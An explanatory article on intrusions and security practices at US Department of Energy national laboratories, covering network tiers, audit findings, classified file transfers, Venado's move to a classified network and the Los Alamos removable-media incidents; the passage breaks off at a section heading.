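# Network breaches at US national laboratories that host supercomputers

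## The laboratories, their supercomputers and who secures them

The US Department of Energy (DOE) owns 17 national laboratories. The oldest grew out of the wartime project to build the atomic bomb. Their work now includes nuclear warheads, particle physics and batteries, and several run some of the world's fastest supercomputers. Intruders, some working for foreign governments, have repeatedly broken into laboratory networks since at least 2003. In the publicly known cases, they mostly reached office systems such as email, personnel files and web servers. How much further they could have gone depends on how each laboratory lays out its network and who guards it.

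### Weapons laboratories and open-science laboratories

Three of the laboratories design and maintain US nuclear weapons: Los Alamos and Sandia in New Mexico, and Lawrence Livermore in California. They belong to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a semi-autonomous agency inside DOE. The last US nuclear test explosion was in 1992, so these laboratories rely on computer simulation to judge whether ageing warheads would still work. Much of that work is classified.

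Ten more laboratories belong to DOE's Office of Science, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Argonne near Chicago, Pacific Northwest in Washington State and the Thomas Jefferson accelerator laboratory in Virginia. They mainly do publishable research, and they let thousands of outside scientists, many of them foreign, use their instruments and computers. Oak Ridge also does some classified work, though, and Livermore publishes plenty of open science. The remaining four laboratories answer to other DOE offices.

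The fastest US supercomputers are split between the NNSA and the Office of Science. Supercomputers are usually compared using the TOP500, a list published every June and November that ranks them by how quickly they solve a very large set of linear equations. In the November 2026 edition, Livermore's El Capitan came second, Oak Ridge's Frontier third and Argonne's Aurora fourth, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). LineShine, in Shenzhen, came first at 2.198 exaflops, compared with 1.809 for El Capitan. An exaflop is a quintillion (10^18) calculations per second. The June list gave Frontier 1.353 exaflops and Aurora 1.012, and placed El Capitan under NNSA and the other two under the Office of Science (TOP500, 2026).

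DOE continues to add supercomputers. Roach (2026) reported in *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* that a new system, Lux, entered the November list at number 14. Lux is the first of two systems that the chipmaker AMD is developing with DOE in a $1 billion deal.

The ranking covers only machines whose owners choose to enter them, and it has become a worse guide to where the world's computing power is. *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一* (翁, 2026), an article in the Chinese outlet Guancha, reports that only 27 of the 500 systems in November were new, the fewest since the list began in 1993, and that the organisers see growth moving to commercial AI clusters. The laboratories are part of that shift through the Genesis Mission, which the Trump administration launched in November 2025 to use their supercomputers and those of private companies for AI and scientific research (翁, 2026).

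### What a laboratory network looks like

The laboratories' networks differ in detail but follow a similar general plan. At the outer edge are public web servers, which have to accept connections from anyone on the internet. Behind them is the business network, which carries email, personnel records, finance and web publishing. Nearly all staff use it every day, and it is much like a large company's network.

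The research systems include supercomputers, their storage, and the control systems of instruments such as accelerators. An outside researcher running a simulation on an open supercomputer doesn't use most of the machine directly. The researcher connects over the internet to a login machine, typically with a password and a one-time code, then prepares a program and puts it in a queue. When enough processors are free, scheduling software runs the program on the compute nodes, the thousands of linked computers that do the calculation. The results are saved to shared storage, and the researcher copies them to their own computer.

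The login machine has to accept connections from outside the laboratory, and the storage holds the work of many groups. An intruder with a researcher's credentials logs in the same way the researcher does and at first does much the same things. Intruders can also get in through employees' laptops. Employees read email on the same laptops they use to log in to research systems, so an intruder who controls one can use it to move between email and those systems.

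The main defence against a breach spreading is segmentation, which means dividing a network into parts and controlling the connections between them. Classified systems are separated most strictly and run on their own networks, with no connection to the internet.

### The stages of an intrusion

Spear phishing, a common way into a network, is deceptive email written to make chosen recipients open a file, follow a link or give up a password. Intruders can also exploit a zero-day, a software flaw for which the maker has not yet released a fix. Either method can give them a foothold, the first machine or account they control inside the network.

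An intruder's first foothold is often of little use in itself, such as the laptop of someone in the travel office. From there the intruder looks for saved passwords, unpatched servers and shared folders, and uses them to reach other machines and accounts in the same organisation, which is called lateral movement. Intruders especially want a privileged account, one with administrative rights over many machines, because its holder can read other people's files, create new accounts and switch off logging. The last stage is exfiltration, copying data out of the victim's network, usually in compressed bundles that look like ordinary traffic.

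Defenders can stop an attack at any of these points, and an intruder who gets in but can go no further does limited harm. The White House's *FY23 FISMA Report* (2024), an annual account of federal cybersecurity, describes such a case at the Treasury Department. A state-sponsored intruder phished an employee's login and held the account for about 15 hours, but could not use it to open any information resources and did not try to move laterally.

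### Who is responsible for security

Most of the people who defend a national laboratory work for a contractor rather than the government. DOE hires a management and operating contractor, which may be a company, a university or a joint venture, to run each laboratory and employ its staff, except at the National Energy Technology Laboratory, which has federal employees. The Battelle Memorial Institute, for example, runs Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. Each contractor's staff patch the servers, set the firewall rules, watch the logs and respond to incidents.

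The contractor answers to a DOE site office, a small team of federal employees who oversee the contract on site. Federal officials also decide whether the risk of operating a given system is acceptable. DOE's chief information officer writes cybersecurity policy for the whole department and, in the years with the best public documentation, ran its Joint Cybersecurity Coordination Center. A DOE web page archived in January 2017 lists the centre's duties as incident response, reporting and tracking, under an order that covered every part of DOE, including NNSA.

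NNSA complicates the division of responsibility for security because it has its own chief information officer and monitoring operation. DOE's Inspector General, an independent auditor and investigator within the department, has complained about this more than once. Route Fifty's *DOE under cyber siege* (2008) reported the Inspector General's finding that the department's 69 organisations supported as many as eight separate groups for analysing intrusions.

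The overlap remained four years later. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Follow-up Audit of the Department's Cyber Security Incident Management Program* (2012) put the annual budget of the department's coordination centre at about $9.8 million and that of NNSA's response centre at about $15.5 million. A third programme, at about $4.8 million, ran network sensors at sites that volunteered. Los Alamos and Sandia's California site, both NNSA laboratories, used that programme's sensors instead of NNSA's. With this arrangement, it is hard to say who would have first noticed an intruder moving from one laboratory to another.

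### The main incidents

The publicly known breaches and losses vary widely. Some happened at DOE offices or affiliated sites rather than at a laboratory, one was an attempt with no confirmed entry, and in one a person physically carried material out.

| Date | Where | Way in | Publicly reported loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003–2005 | Sandia, along with military and defence-industry networks ("Titan Rain") | Scanning for vulnerable machines | Nothing specific for Sandia |
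| 2006 | Los Alamos | None over the network: a worker took material home on paper and memory sticks | Classified documents |
| Late 2007 | Oak Ridge | Phishing email with attachments | Personal data of past visitors |
| April 2011 | Oak Ridge | Spear phishing | A small amount of data, contents undisclosed |
| July 2011 | Pacific Northwest and Jefferson | Public web server at Pacific Northwest; undisclosed at Jefferson | Nothing specific |
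| January 2013 | DOE headquarters | Undisclosed | Personal data of several hundred employees |
| July 2013 | DOE personnel database | Web application running outdated software | Personal data of more than 104,000 people |
| 2020 | NNSA and other parts of DOE | Tampered update to SolarWinds network-management software | Nothing specific; DOE reported malware on business networks only |
| Summer 2022 | Brookhaven, Argonne and Livermore | Fake login pages aimed at scientists | No confirmed entry |
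| Mid-2023 | Waste Isolation Pilot Plant and Oak Ridge Associated Universities | Zero-day in a file-transfer product | Personal data of about 100,000 people |
| November 2023 | Idaho | Human-resources system hosted outside the laboratory | Personal data of current and former staff |
| July 2025 | NNSA | Zero-day in Microsoft SharePoint | No classified data, according to DOE |

SANS's security newsletter *NewsBites* (2011) covered both 2011 cases in the week of the second. Officials cut the laboratory's internet connection in each case. Security Affairs' *Department of Energy hacked 159 times between 2010 and 2014* reports that the breach at headquarters affected 14 servers and 20 workstations. In the White House account, the 2023 total combines 34,000 people in a health-monitoring programme for former DOE workers with about 66,000 people connected with the Office of Science.

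No supercomputer appears among the reported losses. That could mean that intruders never got to one, or only that nobody announced it.

### How many intrusions there have been

The best-known count of successful intrusions comes from incident reports that USA Today obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. The paper's reporter Steve Reilly wrote that DOE components logged 1,131 attacks between October 2010 and October 2014, of which 159 succeeded. The Office of Science accounted for 90 of the successes and NNSA for 19. In 53 of the 159, the intruders gained administrative control of a system, recorded as a "root compromise".

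Softpedia's *US Department of Energy Hacked 159 Times in 4 Years* reports that the released documents give the date, the office, the status of the case and the type of attack, which ranges from malicious code and compromised accounts to defaced web pages. Some of the incidents were probably alarming, but DOE removed the details, so the documents don't show what anyone took. Softpedia interpreted the root compromises as a sign of state-backed spies, but that inference is weak because ordinary criminals take over administrator accounts too. The computer engineer Manimaran Govindarasu was more careful. He told Reilly that an intruder with root access can do anything on the computer, but that nobody outside DOE knew whether the compromised computers were critical systems or simple office machines.

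The split between offices also does not prove that NNSA had better defences, because the Office of Science has more than three times as many laboratories, and they are far more open to outsiders. The records do not show how many machines each office had or how closely each was looking for breaches.

Comparisons over time are even less reliable. SC Magazine's *DOE infosec weaknesses led to 199 intrusions* reported 199 intrusions, affecting 3,531 systems, in fiscal year 2004. There is good reason to doubt that this count and the later figure of roughly 40 a year in 2010–2014 define an intrusion the same way, so the apparent fivefold drop may not be real. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General counted over 2,300 incidents between October 2009 and March 2012, or about 77 a month, while the USA Today records, which overlap with that period for a year and a half, average about 24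 a month. According to another audit, from 2012, the Department of Energy reported nearly 3,000 "cyber-related incidents" over four years. The Inspector General's *The Department's Cyber Security Incident Management Program* (2008) counted only incidents serious enough to require a report to law enforcement, and found 132 in fiscal 2006, 22 percent more than the year before.

Some incidents were never counted. In 2012, the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General found that staff at seven sites had failed to report 31 of the 148 incidents that auditors checked. The instructions were vague about what to report. Most of the sites left out anything their internal monitoring devices had detected, a serious omission because these devices catch intruders who are already past the outer defences. Route Fifty noted in 2008 that a few sites had opted out of monitoring or disabled the sensors.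 A 2013 Department of Energy audit report found that the department had also omitted contractor-owned and contractor-operated systems from the security performance metrics it was supposed to report, although contractors run nearly all the laboratories.

A rising incident count can also reflect better detection. Federal agencies reported 32,211 incidents in fiscal 2023, up 9.9 percent, and the White House relayed their explanation that they had improved at detecting and tracking them. About 99 percent were rated "unsubstantiated or inconsequential", the lowest category, and none were rated high or severe. Under a separate definition, however, agencies declared 11 "major incidents" that year, including the theft of data on 100,000 people from DOE's two sites. A raw total counts a major incident the same as an inconsequential one, even though it matters more than thousands of them.

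More recent DOE figures often count weaknesses that auditors found in the department's controls, rather than intrusions. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Management Letter* for fiscal 2025, for example, lists 33 cybersecurity findings, 13 of them repeated from earlier years. Press coverage has sometimes confused weaknesses with attacks. CIO Insight's *Audit of U.S. Energy Department Networks Reveals Multiple Cyber Attacks* reported a 60 percent rise for 2011, but the rise was in security problems that auditors had found, not in break-ins. The figure of 159 is best read as a minimum for its four years, because it includes only the successful intrusions that somebody noticed, recognised as reportable and recorded.

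## Separating open, protected and classified networks

The weapons laboratories divide their computers into three broad tiers: open networks for outside collaborators, protected networks for sensitive unclassified work, and classified networks with no internet connection. Whether an intruder who can read a physicist's email can also reach a weapons simulation depends first on which networks hold them. Los Alamos is the best-documented case, because the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published one report on its unclassified network and another on its classified one. Los Alamos keeps most of its computing instructions behind a login, but Livermore publishes many of its own, which show in more detail how people and files move between tiers.

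### The tiers at Los Alamos

GAO's *Information Security* (2008) describes four parts of the unclassified network at Los Alamos. An open network carries the laboratory's public internet presence and should hold nothing sensitive. A visitor network lets guests check their email. A collaboration network gives outside scientists access to supercomputers. Every other unclassified computer goes on the protected network by default.

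Los Alamos names its computing networks by colour. The collaborative network is turquoise, and researchers with an account can reach it from anywhere, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's instructions to its staff for using Los Alamos machines. Researchers log in to a gateway machine with a username and a code from a hardware token, then connect to the login machine of a supercomputer such as Chicoma. The yellow network is also unclassified and appears to be the protected network in GAO's account. Classified machines, such as the supercomputer Crossroads, are on the red network.

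The protected network held sensitive information, including export-controlled technology, companies' proprietary information, data on naval reactors, and employees' Social Security numbers and biometric records. It also held "unclassified controlled nuclear information", a legal category for facts that the government restricts but does not classify, such as security arrangements at nuclear sites. In 2008 GAO counted over 25,000 devices and 13,000 users on the unclassified side. In May of that year, 688 foreign nationals had access, including 301 from countries that DOE considers sensitive, such as China, India and Russia, and some could log in remotely.

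The classified network was much smaller, with about 3,900 computers and devices and 3,800 users, according to GAO's *Information Security* (2009). It could hold information up to Secret-Restricted Data, the level that generally covers nuclear weapon design, but nothing Top Secret. Users needed a security clearance and a work-related reason to see a given kind of information. The laboratory had to protect everything on the network as Secret-Restricted Data, including any unclassified files.

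Classified networks have no internet connection, but the three weapons laboratories exchange files over a classified network that links them, using transfer tools provided by Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. A Livermore scientist who has a Los Alamos account and has logged in to a classified machine at Livermore can open a session on Crossroads without typing another password. This makes shared weapons work easier, but someone who misuses an account at one laboratory may be able to reach classified machines at another. In June 2026 NNSA (2026) announced a cloud service for Secret-Restricted Data, set up with Amazon Web Services, so classified computing now also involves a commercial supplier.

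### What each tier may hold

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory publishes the data rules for its similar tiers and explains how to access those tiers in its *Access Prerequisites*.

| Livermore tier | May hold | Must not hold | How users connect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collaboration zone | Export-controlled data and most other controlled unclassified information | Classified data, unclassified controlled nuclear information, naval reactor data | Mostly over the public internet |
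| Restricted zone | All of the above except classified data | Classified data | Through the laboratory's virtual private network or an equivalent weapons-laboratory network |
| Secure computing facility | Data up to Secret-Restricted Data | Anything above that level | Through a dedicated classified network |

Even the collaboration zone can hold data that would interest a foreign government. The other tiers rely on strict limits on what collaboration-zone users can reach. According to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Accessing the Collaboration and Restricted Zones, a.k.a. "The Enclave"*, nobody may log in to restricted-zone machines or use the laboratory's business services from the collaboration zone. An intruder with an outside scientist's password and token therefore can't take the ordinary route into the business network.

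Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory tightened the separation between its networks when it made the collaboration zone easier to enter. It told users that they would no longer need a virtual private network (an encrypted connection for remote users) to reach the zone, and that foreign nationals from sensitive countries would be admitted. In the same set of changes, it moved work on restricted files to separate machines and limited connections from the zone back to staff desktops.

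### Sending files up to a classified network

Scientists who write code on unclassified machines need a way to copy it to the classified side. At Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, the approved route is a file interchange service with a server on each network, according to the lab's user guide. A user needs accounts on both sides and a computer coordinator's approval, which doesn't expire.

To send a file, the user connects to the unclassified server from a machine on the laboratory site. A direct connection from elsewhere won't work, even over the virtual private network. The user copies the file into a folder named TO. Software checks the TO folders every few minutes and sends whatever it finds across a one-way link, without a classifier having to look at it. The file usually arrives in the user's FROM folder on the classified server within 10 to 15 minutes, and the user logs in there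 to fetch it.

A one-way link, often called a data diode, typically has only a transmitter on the unclassified side and only a receiver on the classified side. Because the link has no hardware for sending data back, a badly written firewall rule can't open a return path.

Malware can still travel over the link to the classified network. Livermore makes each user responsible for guarding against viruses in the files they send. Malicious code that got across could corrupt or delete classified data, although it couldn't use the link to send that data out.

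### Bringing files down

Livermore uses magnetic tape and human reviewers to move files from more restricted networks to less restricted ones. Users must say what kinds of files they want to move, get approval from a division leader or department head, and renew the permission every year. They can send only text files, except through a special process for images and films.

The user places a file on the classified transfer server and contacts a derivative classifier, an employee authorized to decide whether a document contains information classified under existing rules. If the classifier judges the file unclassified, it joins the transfer queue, and operators copy it to tape and carry the tape to the unclassified server. That takes another hour or two. Because classifiers log in to the classified transfer machines, they need a Q clearance, which DOE requires for its most sensitive nuclear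 information. They may not review their own files, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *File Interchange Service (FIS) Derivative Classifier (DC) Pool Change* (2022).

Moving files from a classified network to an unclassified one is harder than moving them the other way, because a device can enforce the direction of data flow but can't reliably detect whether a file contains a secret. A column of temperatures from a simulation might describe a published experiment or part of a warhead, and a filter that checks only the format couldn't distinguish them. A reviewer can read a text file from start to finish, which is probably why Livermore allows little else to be moved down. Mistakes are also much more serious in this direction, because someone could copy a classified file before anyone notices the error.

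The Code of Federal Regulations also requires a person specially designated as a classifier to review anything that might contain Restricted Data, the legal category that covers nuclear weapon design. DOE must also review such material before public release, so passing the transfer review doesn't clear a file for publication. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory reminds users of this on the request form.

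Classification review is slow. Gelbard and Hamilton estimate in *Artificial Intelligence for Derivative Security Classification* that manual classification takes up millions of hours of government labour. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory says its staff carried unclassified documents to reviewers by hand until March 2020, then built a system for remote review. David DeProspero, an engineer at the Air Force Research Laboratory, told the defence association AFCEA that moving information between classification levels is among the hardest jobs in military computing. Review also protects only the files that people submit, so it did not stop a Los Alamos scientist who copied classified files to unmarked disks in 1999 and took them off the site.

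### What GAO found on the unclassified network

GAO's auditors examined the protected network at Los Alamos between May 2007 and September 2008. The laboratory had some good defences, including a system for detecting intrusions, but there were several ways around them. Users needed a hardware token, a PIN and a one-time code to get onto the network, but they could then create an ordinary password for email and file sharing. An intruder already on the network would have needed only that password to read a user's email and shared files.

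The devices that separated parts of the network were vulnerable. Staff shared default usernames and passwords for some network equipment and managed internal firewalls and switches over unencrypted connections. Someone watching that traffic could have learned how to log in to the firewalls and change their rules.

Los Alamos often scanned for known vulnerabilities but did not scan its databases. It had also missed a critical operating-system patch and accepted types of email attachment that could install malicious software. The laboratory could not say exactly how many machines it was defending, and its security plan gave a range of 25,000 to 35,000 systems on a given day. Buildings with network equipment had signs, visible from the street, that identified their contents.

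DOE's overseers had also raised concerns about the foreign users. Los Alamos had added ten firewalls to help confine them, but many worked in offices scattered across the network, where firewalls couldn't separate them from everyone else. The laboratory had assessed the risk of foreign nationals' access to the site only in terms of how the work might benefit their home countries.

Los Alamos had spent about $51.4 million on protecting the network over seven years and said this was too little, while NNSA said the laboratory had never properly justified its requests for more. NNSA accepted all 11 recommendations in GAO's public report and another 41 in a restricted version. GAO looked for weaknesses, not intruders, so its findings do not show that anyone had exploited those weaknesses.

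### What GAO found on the classified network

The public report on the classified network is less specific, because GAO put its examples in a separate classified report. GAO tested five systems critical to the weapons work and found that the laboratory managed passwords so carelessly that a malicious insider might guess a colleague's. The laboratory also gave users more access than their jobs needed and did not always encrypt data as NNSA required. Its logs recorded failed and successful logins but missed other events. GAO's tests found numerous vulnerabilities that the laboratory's tests had missed.

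The most serious finding may have been that Los Alamos did not mark the classification level of individual documents on the network and kept no inventory of them. As a result, the laboratory didn't know how many classified documents were on the network or whether unauthorised people were reading them.

Each division ran its own systems on the classified network in its own way. GAO called the result a "patchwork", as quoted in Route Fifty's *Security lacking for Los Alamos classified network, GAO says* (2009). In February 2009, NNSA had the equivalent of two full-time positions for overseeing security at the laboratory. All 176 people with special privileges on the five systems had taken the general annual course, but the laboratory did not require its system administrators to take specialised training.

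An air gap does little to address most of these problems, because it keeps out outsiders but doesn't restrict the 3,800 people who already had accounts. After the 2006 removal of classified documents, DOE ordered the laboratory's contractor to fix long-standing weaknesses. NNSA's site office certified in January 2009 that the contractor had done everything DOE ordered, but GAO, whose audit was under way at the time, still found significant weaknesses.

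Both reports are good evidence of how separated networks can fail, but they are more than 15 years old, which is too old to be reliable evidence of how secure Los Alamos is today.

### What "no classified data was affected" means

DOE gave an assurance of this kind after the July 2025 breach at NNSA. If true, it rules out the worst outcome, the theft of weapon designs. Such assurances are often plausible, because an intruder who breaks into an internet-facing server can't use it to reach a network that isn't connected to it.

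A claim that no classified system was affected is easier to support than a claim that no classified data was stolen. Employees sometimes put classified information on unclassified machines by mistake, so investigators can't be sure that none was stolen until they know which files the intruder took and what was in them. Claims about the classified network also depend on good records. With the unmarked files and incomplete logs that GAO described in 2009, Los Alamos could have said only that it had seen no misuse.

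The assurance that no classified data was affected also leaves out everything the government protects without classifying it. DOE could truthfully give that assurance even if an intruder had copied the naval reactor data, the export-controlled technology and the biometric records from a protected network. At an open-science laboratory, where nearly all the work is unclassified, it would remain true even if someone took all the data stored on a supercomputer.

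Under classification rules, a collection of files can also be classified even when each file in it is not, if the files together reveal something that none of them reveals alone. Suppose an intruder takes several years of purchase orders, travel bookings and calendars. An order for an unusual alloy reveals little by itself, but combined with the names of the engineers who flew to a test site a week after the alloy arrived, it might show what the laboratory is building and how far along it is. A classifier reviews the files someone submits, not the collection an intruder has gathered from hundreds of accounts, so possibly nobody has ever judged what that collection reveals. There is no public estimate of how much foreign governments have learned from the laboratories in this way.

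When a laboratory announces that a breach did not affect its classified network, it tends to mean that no classified data was stolen. An intruder on an unclassified machine could also alter a program that a scientist later transfers to the classified network, where it would run on classified data. No publicly known breach is known to have involved this, but a laboratory could hardly rule it out within days of a breach.

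### Moving Venado to a classified network

Laboratories generally put a whole supercomputer, including its storage and login machines, on one tier. The most sensitive data it will process determines the lowest tier it can be on, and people who aren't allowed on the chosen tier can't use the machine at all. Los Alamos's next two large systems follow this pattern. Mission is for national security work, and the laboratory says Vision will be available for unclassified work.

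A laboratory can also move a machine to a different network after installing it, as Los Alamos National Laboratory did with Venado, a supercomputer it inaugurated in April 2024. Nextgov/FCW's *Los Alamos charts a new path on AI research with Venado launch* (2024) reported that the laboratory intended it for both public and classified research. For its first year, Venado ran unclassified science, including studies of materials, DNA and the power grid. In January 2025, the laboratory announced that it would move the machine to a classified network and run OpenAI's models on it.

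Mark Chadwick, who oversees simulation and computation at Los Alamos, said in the laboratory's *Venado's Yearlong Voyage Powers Vital AI Science* (2025) that the move had always been planned, but that rapid progress in AI had made it happen quickly. The exact date is unclear. On August 28, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) wrote that Venado had moved earlier in the year, while Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (April 2026) dates the move to August. Researchers at all three weapons laboratories now use Venado for work that includes studying how plutonium ages.

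Vox reported that the move cut off some research projects. Scientists without a clearance, who would include many students and outside collaborators, lost access to the machine. Those with a clearance can keep using it for national security work, but they can't download a software library from the internet straight onto a classified machine, and they need a classification review before they can show results to an uncleared co-author. Moving the machine back would be difficult because the laboratory would first have to erase or replace every component that might still hold classified data.

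Unclassified users still have other machines, such as Chicoma, but they face a long wait for a successor to Venado. In August 2025 Los Alamos planned to install another AI machine for basic research in 2026, and Vox expected both Mission and Vision that summer. By July 2026 the schedule had slipped. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Codesign results in powerful technology for Mission and Vision supercomputers* (2026) gives 2027 and 2028 for the full deployment of the two machines. Only the first part of Mission, the classified machine, is due before the end of 2026.

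## Controlling removable media in classified areas

The air gap between a classified network and the internet keeps outside hackers out, but people still carry data across it. Weapons scientists back up files, ship measurements to the plants that assemble warheads and load laptops for fieldwork, and for decades they used tapes, disks and removable drives to do it. Anyone taking a large amount of data off an air-gapped network usually has to carry it out on something portable. Los Alamos had four well-known scares over portable material between 1999 and 2006, though nothing had gone missing in the most expensive one.

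DOE calls these items "classified removable electronic media". Items that hold Secret-Restricted Data, Top Secret files or certain specially sensitive information are "accountable". In 2004 Los Alamos had to count its accountable items at least once a year and report any that were missing, according to GAO's *Stand-Down Of Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2005).

### Wen Ho Lee's tapes

Wen Ho Lee worked in X Division, the part of Los Alamos that designs nuclear weapons. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Report on the Government's Handling of the Investigation and Prosecution* (2001) describes how he copied design files to tape between 1993 and 1997. He collected the files in a directory on the classified part of the laboratory's computer system, moved them to the unclassified part, which was accessible from the internet, and then sent them to a workstation with a tape drive. *Statement by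 FBI Director Louis J. Freeh Concerning Wen Ho Lee Case* puts the total at 806 megabytes on ten tapes, or roughly 400,000 pages. The copying took nearly 40 hours, spread over about 70 days. A microSD card can now hold more than a thousand times as much data.

The classified and unclassified parts shared a file system with no true air gap between them, and Lee could move files from one to the other himself. A monitoring system flagged his activity in 1993 and 1997. The FBI was investigating him by 1997 but did not learn of either alert until April 1999.

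That investigation concerned how China had obtained design information on the W-88, a US Navy warhead. Investigators found a list of the copied files in Lee's office two weeks after the laboratory fired him in March 1999. By September the government had begun a new inquiry into the W-88, and Lee was apparently no longer a suspect.

The criminal case was therefore about the tapes. Prosecutors charged Lee with 59 counts in December 1999 and persuaded a judge to deny him bail. He spent 278 days in jail, much of it in solitary confinement. In September 2000 he pleaded guilty to one count of unlawfully retaining national defence information and went free. The judge, James Parker, apologised from the bench and said the executive branch had led the court astray.

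Lee's plea established that he had made the tapes and had no right to keep them. The Congressional Research Service's *China* notes that prosecutors never charged him with espionage. They did not show that anyone else had seen the data. The most serious counts depended on intent, and prosecutors had no direct evidence that he meant to harm the United States or help another country. Lee swore that he had never let the material compromise national security. Seven of the ten tapes were still missing when the Senate committee published its report in December 2001.

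Experts also disagreed about how much the tapes mattered. A senior Los Alamos official testified that the files could "change the global strategic balance" in the wrong hands. The files included the source codes that simulate a thermonuclear explosion and "input decks", which describe the shape and materials of actual weapons. John Richter, a weapons scientist who testified for the defence, said that 99 percent of the material was unclassified, but later explained that he meant only the codes. The defence pointed out that the government allowed people to send information at the same classification level by registered mail. The Senate committee found the government's experts more convincing on the value of the files, but concluded that the government had never justified holding Lee in such harsh conditions.

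Lee's lawyers argued that investigators had singled him out because he was ethnically Chinese, and a former head of counterintelligence at Los Alamos agreed. The Senate committee rejected this claim. No court ruled on it, because Lee entered his plea shortly before the government was due to give Parker a large set of documents on the question.

### The hard drives behind the copier

By June 2000, Los Alamos had restricted the transfer of large files from classified to unclassified systems. Its director, John Browne, mentioned the change while explaining another loss, the disappearance of two hard drives from a vault in X Division (Route Fifty, *Hard drives probably disappeared in March, FBI says*, 2000). Each drive was about the size of a deck of cards and fitted the laptops of the Nuclear Emergency Search Team, which trains to find and disable nuclear devices.

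Team members noticed the loss on May 7, when a wildfire threatened the laboratory and they went to move the drives to safety. The rules gave them eight hours to report it, but senior managers did not hear until June 1, according to a review for the president by former senator Howard Baker and former congressman Lee Hamilton (*Science and Security in the Service of the Nation*, 2000). Some employees argued that the drives had not really been missing until May 30, when staff established that a sister laboratory didn't have them. The last full inventory had been in January (Route Fifty, *Top officials promise to solve mystery of disappearing, reappearing drives*, 2000), so the drives could have been gone for up to five months.

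On June 16 investigators found both drives behind a photocopier down the hall, in a room they had already searched several times. An official told the Los Angeles Times (*Lost Los Alamos Hard Drives Found Behind Lab Copier*) that someone had probably been too frightened to come forward and had dropped them there. The FBI closed its inquiry after seven months. It had found no evidence of espionage and could not determine who was responsible, IT World Canada reported.

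Recovering the drives did not prove the secrets were safe, because copying a drive leaves the original intact. Browne conceded that any of the 26 people with unrestricted access to the vault could have taken the drives home and copied them. Baker and Hamilton recommended bar codes, a sign-out procedure, and encryption, which would have made such a copy useless to anyone without the key. They also wanted the government to protect a collection of secrets more strictly than any single document in it.

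Their other main recommendation was to end the department's policy of "zero tolerance" for security errors. They argued that staff at Los Alamos were too afraid of prosecution to volunteer information about a mistake. One employee told them to offer an amnesty if they wanted the truth about the drives. The way the drives reappeared fits this explanation, although nobody has proved it.

### The disks that never existed

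Los Alamos kept losing track of media. *Another Computer Hard Drive is Missing at Los Alamos*, by the watchdog group POGO, reported a hard drive missing since October 2002. Ten disks went missing in December 2003, and another item in May 2004. After the December loss, the laboratory moved data from disks to its secure networks and destroyed the disks, which cut its stock from over 80,000 items to about 35,000.

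On July 7, 2004, Los Alamos staff reported that they could not find two classified disks listed in the inventory. A week later, a laser partially blinded a student who was not wearing eye protection. Laboratory officials told GAO that in both cases employees had ignored procedures and then tried to cover up what had happened. The director, Peter Nanos, stopped all work with classified removable media on July 15 and ordered a complete inventory. *UC Halts Los Alamos' Classified Work* (Hoffman, 2004) reported that a spokesman expected the inventory to take days. On July 16, Nanos extended the stoppage, or "stand-down", to nearly the whole laboratory. A week later, the deputy energy secretary halted work with accountable media across DOE.

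Managers at Los Alamos sorted the laboratory's work into 384 activities and rated 341 of them low-risk, including office work and unclassified computing. Employees could resume these after meeting their supervisors one-on-one and completing some reading and training. Riskier work needed a self-assessment, a board review, and approval from both Nanos and the local NNSA manager. Anything that used classified media also needed the deputy energy secretary's approval. Employees had permission to restart all the low-risk work by mid-August, but the last classified media library did not reopen until late January 2005, and the stand-down officially ended on May 27.

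The supercomputers ran throughout. Livermore and other laboratories could use them, but Los Alamos's own scientists could do no classified computing until mid-September.

By mid-August 2004, news reports were claiming that the missing disks had never existed, according to Physics Today's *Los Alamos halts work in wake of apparent security breach* (2004). DOE confirmed this the following January. Staff had entered bar codes in the inventory for disks they expected to make but never made. GAO found that the responsible employees later falsified the inventory records to hide the mistake. In a memo that The Spokesman-Review quoted, deputy energy secretary Kyle McSlarrow called the accounting trouble a symptom of "a much broader disease of failure to follow procedures".

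The department still punished the University of California, which ran Los Alamos. It paid the university $2.9 million of a possible $8.7 million management fee, the largest such cut it had ever imposed on a national laboratory, according to *Nuke Lab Fee Slashed* (2005). NNSA's head, Linton Brooks, accepted that no disks were missing but called the weaknesses in controlling classified material unacceptable, SpaceWar reported.

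### What the stand-down cost

Los Alamos estimated that the stand-down cost $121 million, while NNSA estimated up to $370 million. GAO concluded that neither figure was accurate, because the laboratory had not recorded how much time employees spent on the stand-down. Los Alamos said that reconstructing the records from October 2004 would take over 16,000 hours and probably not produce a better estimate.

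The estimates differ mainly in how they treat a unit that has restarted some of its work. GAO gave the example of a unit that spends $10,000 a day on labour and divides its time between low-risk work (40 percent), moderate-risk work (50 percent) and high-risk work (10 percent).

| Work the unit has restarted | Daily cost, Los Alamos method | Daily cost, NNSA method |
|---|---|---|
| None | $10,000 | $10,000 |
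| Low-risk | $6,000 | $10,000 |
| Low- and moderate-risk | $1,000 | $10,000 |
| All | $0 | $0 |

NNSA's method therefore counts much ordinary work as lost, and NNSA called the result an upper bound. The Los Alamos figure is too low because it leaves out the cost of management and administration that supported the stopped work. Including these costs would have raised it to about $155 million. The true cost was probably between $155 million and $370 million, at a laboratory that spent about $2 billion a year. Neither estimate includes the cost of later repairs and delays, though NNSA thought its figure was high enough to cover them.

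Keeping data on disks directly caused some of the delays. The Pantex plant in Texas, which assembles and dismantles warheads, finished hazard analyses for two weapons late, one by about three months and the other by about six, mainly because it could not get information stored on classified media. At Los Alamos, the simulation programme missed 3 of its 13 milestones for the year. Almost all the laboratory's programmes had recovered by the end of September 2005, but some weapons programmes did so by leaving less time to analyse tests and fix problems.

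### Was the stand-down worth it?

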